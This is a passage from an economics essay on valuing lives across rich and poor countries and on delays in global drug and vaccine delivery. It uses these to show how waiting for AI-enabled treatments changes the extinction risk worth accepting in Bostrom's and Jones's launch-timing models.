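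Delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries blocked the chapter's summary at a meeting in Geneva that July. They called for one value for everyone, preferably the higher one. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had already written to other governments that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". According to India Environment Portal's *Choppy weather at climate meet* (1995), the objecting governments, which also included Peru, said the work "contained errors". Critics in rich countries included Crispin Tickell, a senior environmental adviser to the British prime minister, who called the figures "ludicrous", The Independent reported.

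David Pearce of University College London, one of the economists, refused to change the chapter and called the dispute "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He said a common value might be legitimate, but the IPCC hadn't asked for one and there was no scientific basis for using the highest value. The critics feared that low values for poor people's lives would make climate action look too expensive. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a pressure group in London, pointed out that the economists put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of gross world product, and the cost of preventing it at more than 2 percent.

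Meyer also noticed that the values of life assumed poor countries would stay poor, whereas the IPCC's emissions forecasts assumed they would get richer. A model of AI would make the same mistake if it valued lives at today's incomes while predicting growth of 10 percent a year.

The two sides also disagreed about whether valuing all lives equally would change the result. David Pearce said that averaging the values would make little difference. Times Higher Education reported that, according to the summary, the economists would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally. These statements could both be true if they refer to different common values. When deaths are spread evenly across the world's population, replacing each country's VSL with the global average leaves the total unchanged, while using the rich-country value for everyone makes it much larger. If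 deaths are concentrated in poor countries, using the global average also raises the total.

Human extinction is a simple case, because it would kill people in every country in proportion to population. Valuing each country's lives separately, with an elasticity of 1, gives the same $13.2 trillion for a 0.1-point cut in risk as valuing every life at the average. The dispute that split the IPCC therefore matters less for the cost of extinction than for climate damage, but it matters a great deal for counting benefits that reach only some countries.

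By December 1995, governments had recorded their reservations about the unequal values in the approved summary, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1995). The IPCC later changed its approach. *The Use of Average Damages*, from its third assessment in 2001, explains that many analysts find unequal values unacceptable in a policy that the whole international community must decide. It describes applying an average VSL to every country and cites an estimate of about $1 million. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) still lists the difficulty of valuing lives fairly across very different incomes as a limitation of such studies.

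Most economists still use income-adjusted values. The OECD recommends them as the default and reports that most climate models still adjust the VSL to each country's income. It accepts that one value may be better for a closely linked group such as the European Union, or for a policy like climate protection that affects many countries at once. Extinction risk from AI fits the second exception well because it affects every country.

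The main argument for unequal values is that they respect what people want. Someone who earns $837 a year would much rather have $10,000 in cash than a 0.1-percentage-point cut in their risk of death, so a government that spends $10,000 per person on the cut isn't doing what its citizens would choose. This argument is convincing when the citizens pay for the cut or could have the cash instead. It is much less convincing when people elsewhere create the risk and nobody offers the poor anything, because what a poor person can afford to pay for safety is a bad measure of what others owe for endangering them.

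### Equity weights and who pays

Equity weighting tries to keep the information in people's own choices while correcting for their incomes. It multiplies each person's gains and losses by

weight = (average income ÷ own income)^ε

where ε sets how strongly the analyst favors the poor. With an ε of 1 and the world's average income, a dollar counts as 17 dollars if it goes to someone in a low-income country and as 16 cents if it goes to an American.

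Multiplying the transferred VSLs by these weights gives $1.6 million for both the low-income country ($94,000 × 17) and the United States ($10 million × 0.16). This is why the IPCC says that using one average value amounts to weighting by income with an elasticity of one. It adds that such weights roughly match how governments redistribute income.

The weights apply to costs as well as benefits, which analysts sometimes forget. If Americans pay for a safety program, each dollar they spend counts as 16 cents, so they could spend up to $10 million ($1.6 million ÷ 0.16) for each life saved, in any country. If people in the low-income country pay, each dollar they spend counts as $17, and the limit is $94,000.

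Either the US value for everyone or income-adjusted values can be right, depending on who pays. A rich country that pays for AI safety can reasonably value a foreign life at $10 million if it gives foreigners equal weight. It would be wrong to tell a poor country to spend its own money at that rate. The $82 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk would make sense only as an amount for Americans or equally rich people to pay, and they couldn't afford it.

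The weights have to match the income elasticity of the VSL, or they produce strange results. With an elasticity of 1 and an ε of 2, a life in a low-income country would count as $27 million and an American life as $257,000. An analyst could get this result by taking ε from a utility function with a gamma of 2 and the elasticity from the OECD. Economists would need to solve Kaplow's puzzle about these two numbers before they could safely combine them.

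### The values philanthropists use

Large donors who compare programs across countries have mostly settled on values that don't depend on the recipient's income. Coefficient Giving, a US funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, set out its approach in 2021. It values a year of healthy life as much as $100,000 given to people who earn $50,000 a year. It also assumes log utility, so an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. A healthy year is therefore worth two years' income to anyone, which is about $1,700 for someone who earns $837 a year. But the funder would pay the same amount to save that year wherever the person lives.

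GiveWell, which recommends charities that work mainly in poor countries, measures benefits in units of doubling one person's consumption for a year. In its 2020 weights, preventing a young child's death was worth a little under 120 of these units. GiveWell based the weights partly on donors' views and partly on a survey of people in Ghana and Kenya. With log utility, they imply that a child's life is worth around 80 years of consumption, compared with 240 for a 40-year-old in Jones's calibration (six for each of 40 remaining years).

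Coefficient Giving's figure amounts to a v of about 2. With a gamma of 2, Jones's formula then gives a cut-off of 12 percent for faster growth alone and 35 percent with halved mortality, compared with Jones's 5 and 29 percent. But a donor who used this lower v to decide how much to pay for a given cut in extinction risk would pay only a third as much as Jones's v of 6 implies.

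## When and where the added years would arrive

Jones and Bostrom both assume that death rates fall everywhere as soon as AI succeeds, so a new treatment would reach a village in Malawi on the same day as a hospital in Boston. Bostrom doubts, however, that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because treatments have to pass clinical trials and then take time to reach people around the world. Superintelligence might speed up the discoveries, but someone would still have to make and deliver the treatments.

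### How slowly treatments have spread

In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman tracked 642 drugs across 76 countries from 1983 to 2002. In high-income countries, a quarter of new drugs went on sale within two years of their first launch anywhere. In low-income countries this took nine years. Many drugs never arrived. Ten years after a drug's first launch, the average chance that a given country sold it was 41 percent. Some of these gaps did no harm, because a better drug had come along or the disease was rare locally. But the difference between rich and poor countries was just as clear for the more valuable drugs. The figures record when a drug first went on sale, not when most patients could get it.

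Childhood vaccines spread even more slowly. In *Implementing new health interventions in developing countries*, Brooks, Smith and colleagues (2012) studied vaccines against hepatitis B, rotavirus, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis. Five years after regulators first approved these vaccines, no low-income country used any of them. After ten years, an average of 4 percent did. Finland began giving all children the Hib vaccine in 1986 and the United States in 1987, according to *Long Term Impact of Conjugate Vaccines on Haemophilus influenzae Meningitis*. At least 90 percent of high-income countries had followed by 2004, but only about 15 percent of low-income countries had done so by 2003.

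The first country to adopt a vaccine can also be years ahead of the rest. *Assessing vaccine introduction and uptake timelines in Gavi-supported countries* (Luthra, Zimmermann Jin and colleagues, 2021) covers vaccines funded by Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries pay for them. The median time from a vaccine's first license to its first use in a Gavi-supported country was 5.4 years. Reaching half of the target coverage across all these countries took another 6.1 years, though that figure comes from only three vaccines.

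The Covid-19 vaccines spread much faster. Gavi reports that COVAX, a program to supply poorer countries, delivered almost 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories between 2021 and 2023. But a person whose dose came in 2023 had already lived through much of the danger.

HIV treatment shows that a delay can last for years but also end. Since late 1996, doctors in rich countries have used three-drug combinations that turned a fatal disease into a manageable one. Large-scale treatment in poorer countries began only in 2003, according to Ford, Calmy and Mills in *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*. The UN's *Global AIDS treatment drive takes off* reports that in 2002 about 50,000 of the 4 million Africans in urgent need could get the drugs.

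AIDS deaths peaked at 2.1 million in 2004, eight years after the treatment became available, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026). The number of people on treatment worldwide rose from 7.6 million in 2010 to 16.8 million (47 percent of everyone with HIV) in 2015 and 32.1 million (78 percent) in 2025. Treatment therefore took about 20 years to reach half of all people with HIV. Early medical guidance caused part of this delay by reserving treatment for people whose immune systems were already badly damaged. Eastern and southern Africa now treats about 85 percent of people with HIV, slightly more than western Europe and North America.

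### Why poor countries wait

Price was the most obvious obstacle to HIV treatment. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered the three drugs for less than a dollar a day. Ford and colleagues report that competition among such firms cut the yearly price from $10,000 to about $50 within ten years. Large donor programs had mostly refused to pay for treatment, but they started paying for it in 2003.

Patents keep prices high, but they also give companies a reason to enter a small market. Cockburn and colleagues estimate that long patents shorten the wait for a drug's launch by about 55 percent, and that strict price controls lengthen it by at least 25 percent. These results are consistent with the history of HIV drugs, because a patented drug may go on sale sooner at a price that few people can afford, while a cheap copy reaches far more patients.

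Regulation and testing cause separate delays. Companies usually have to win approval in each country, and a trial in one region may not convince health officials in another. According to Rethink Priorities' *Vaccine delivery*, companies first tested the current generation of rotavirus vaccines only in Europe and the Americas, and a global recommendation had to wait for studies elsewhere. Until 2006, poor countries that wanted help with the Hib vaccine needed local data on a bacterium that is hard to grow in a laboratory. Recommendations seem to matter a lot, since Brooks and colleagues found that countries began using a product at about twice the rate after the World Health Organization (WHO) first recommended it.

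Much of this work can happen before a product is ready. A vaccine against meningitis A reached its first mass campaign only 0.6 years after licensing. Luthra and colleagues link this short delay to early recommendations and quick quality checks by WHO.

Even when a drug is free, someone has to give it to patients. Malawi had one-hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States, and more than half of Mozambique's doctors worked in the capital. Several African countries therefore trained nurses to manage HIV treatment without waiting for trials, and later trials found that this worked.

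People and governments also have to want the treatment. Rethink Priorities names low take-up by countries as a main cause of delay for typhoid vaccines. Income alone doesn't explain which vaccines a country adopts. *Status of New Vaccine Introduction* reports that by 2021, 71 percent of low-income countries had not introduced the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, compared with 12 percent of high-income countries. But only 25 percent of low-income countries had not introduced the rotavirus vaccine, compared with 49 percent of high-income countries. Rotavirus kills mostly young children in poor countries, so those countries had more reason to introduce the vaccine.

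### A faster rollout in 2025 and 2026

Lenacapavir, an injection that almost completely prevents HIV infection for six months, has avoided some of these delays. US regulators approved it in June 2025. Eswatini received doses five months later, according to Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*.

The manufacturer, Gilead, also licensed six other companies to make cheap versions for 120 low- and middle-income countries without paying royalties. The first of these versions won approval 16 months after the original, according to Unitaid's *U.S. FDA approves first generic injectable lenacapavir for HIV prevention* (2026). ABC News' *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes in low-income countries* (2026) reports that it should cost $40 a year, compared with the original's US list price of $28,218. The first shipment had reached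 Zambia by late November 2026, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026).

Most people who could benefit from lenacapavir have not yet received it. aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* (2026) reports that nearly 66,000 people in nine African countries had started the injections by about July 2026. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, which helped to develop the cheap version, estimates that 20 million people worldwide need preventive HIV drugs.

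Supply has been the main constraint so far. Eswatini's rollout stalled, and officials set aside 10,000 doses so existing patients could get their next injection. Mozambique ran short of both the drug and materials for blood tests. In Kenya, health workers also had to deal with stigma, fears about confidentiality and clinic hours that clashed with patients' jobs. Good planning has cut the time to the first delivery from years to months, but it hasn't yet shortened the time to reach most patients.

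### Whether AI could shorten the wait

Amodei thinks AI would speed up delivery as well as discovery. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he calls 5 to 10 years a reasonable time for perhaps half of AI's health benefits to reach even the poorest countries. He hopes that AI could improve the logistics of health campaigns and that better medicines would be easier to distribute. A one-time vaccine, for example, is much simpler to deliver than a drug people need every time they fall ill.

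The causes of past delays give this argument some support. AI could help companies prepare applications for many regulators at once, or design drugs that are cheap to make and don't need refrigeration. Medical advice from an AI system could reach any clinic with a phone and a connection, and help nurses do work that now requires a doctor, which would matter most where doctors are scarcest.

But software can't give injections, and someone has to pay for the drugs. International funding for HIV programs fell by 18 percent in 2025, the largest drop in almost two decades, even though the treatments work and are cheap. Unlike HIV drugs, a treatment for aging would be wanted by almost every adult in the world at the same time, so patients in poor countries would compete with billions of richer customers for limited supplies. The size of the market would encourage companies to build factories quickly,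 but the first doses would probably go to the people who could pay the most.

A wait of 5 to 10 years seems possible for a simple, cheap treatment with strong donor support. For repeated or complicated therapies, 20 years is a reasonable assumption, because HIV treatment took about that long to reach half of its patients.

### What a delay does to the cut-off risk

Bostrom's life-year model can include a wait between a successful launch and the day treatment reaches a particular person. At a 3 percent discount rate, 40 years without AI count as 18.2 and 1,400 years with it count as 32.6, a gain of 14.4 if treatment arrives at once. If it arrives after *D* years, a successful launch is worth

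18.2 + e^(−0.055 × D) × 14.4

The 0.055 is the sum of the 2.5 percent annual death rate and the 3 percent discount rate. For a wait of 20 years, the exponential term is 0.333, so a successful launch is worth 23.0 years. The cut-off risk is 1 − 18.2/23.0, or about 21 percent, compared with 44 percent for someone who gets treatment at once.

Everyone would face the risk at launch, but some people would wait longer than others for the benefits. If the launch kills everyone, each person loses the same 18.2 discounted years, regardless of how long they would have waited for treatment. If the risk of this is 30 percent, a person who would be treated at once can expect 0.7 × 32.6 = 22.8 discounted years, more than the 18.2 without a launch. A person who would wait 20 years can expect only 0.7 × 23.0 = 16.1, and is better off without a launch.

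The next table gives the cut-offs for several waits. The last two columns count every future year equally.

| Wait for treatment | Share of people who live to receive it | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 1,400 years, no discounting | 60 years, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 97% | 33% |
| 5 years | 88% | 38% | 97% | 31% |
| 10 years | 78% | 31% | 96% | 28% |
| 20 years | 61% | 21% | 95% | 23% |
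| 40 years | 37% | 8% | 93% | 16% |

Delay hardly changes the cut-off for an analyst who doesn't discount and expects people to live 1,400 years, because even a 37 percent chance of such a long life far outweighs the 40 years at stake. Delay matters much more if the analyst discounts or expects only a modest gain in lifespan.

If treatment reached one billion people immediately and the other seven billion after 20 years, a planner who adds up everyone's years at a 3 percent discount rate would get a cut-off of 25 percent, which lies between the cut-offs for the two groups. At any risk between 21 and 44 percent, a launch would benefit the first billion at the expense of everyone else. This conflict arises even though the calculation counts everyone's years equally and doesn't assign different money values to rich and poor lives.

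### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom argues that people who are badly off should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. Old and sick people may die before a later, safer launch. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it brings abundance. Many economists and philosophers give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom concludes that anyone who accepts this view should favor a faster timeline than his main models recommend.

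He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, so their people might be able to wait longer. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The difference is smaller for the average years that living people have left, but it remains. Poor people can still expect to die sooner on average, which he thinks strengthens the case for speed. He also suggests that the worst-off might be those whose whole lives will be shortest. In rich countries, that would mean people of about 80, who will have missed future medical progress but haven't yet outlived their generation by much.

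The argument works if treatment reaches these people soon after the launch. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but he leaves such questions outside the scope of his paper, although the answers can reverse his conclusion.

People lose by waiting for longer life only because they may die before it arrives, and that risk depends heavily on age. The next table therefore replaces the constant death rate with the death rates of US men and keeps the 3 percent discount rate and the 1,400-year lifespan after treatment.

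| Age at launch | Cut-off if treatment arrives at once | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 40 | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| 60 | 52% | 46% | 34% |
| 80 | 76% | 53% | 12% |

With immediate treatment, an 80-year-old should accept far more risk than anyone else, as Bostrom says. With a 20-year wait, the same person should accept the least, because only about 6 percent of 80-year-olds live to 100 at these death rates. The 21 percent in the earlier calculation is too low for people aged 40 or 60 and too high for people aged 20 or 80. (Death rates are higher in poor countries, so waiting costs people there more than the table shows.)

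Delay also weakens the claim that poor people have more to gain. If a successful launch would both lengthen a poor person's life and make it twice as good, the cut-off with immediate access is 72 percent. If both benefits take 20 years to arrive, it falls to 46 percent, almost the same as the 44 percent for a comfortable person who gets longer life at once and no improvement in quality. A 20-year wait cancels nearly all of the poor person's extra reason to accept the risk. Cheap AI services or higher incomes might reach poor people sooner than medical treatment, which would restore part of that extra reason.

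Giving extra weight to the worst-off can then justify more caution. In the example with one billion people at the front of the queue and seven billion behind them, giving the seven billion's interests double weight lowers the world's cut-off from 25 to 23 percent. The effect on timing is larger. If the initial risk is 20 percent and research removes 10 percent of it each year, the best launch date is 2.6 years away for someone with immediate access and almost 10 years away for someone who has to wait another 20 years after the launch.

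Bostrom's concern for the worst-off is still a good reason to want treatments quickly. But a patient would be treated a year sooner whether AI is launched a year earlier or its treatments are delivered a year faster, and only the earlier launch gives up a year of safety research. Shortening the wait after launch from 20 years to 10 would raise the cut-off for people treated last from 21 to 31 percent without making the launch more dangerous.
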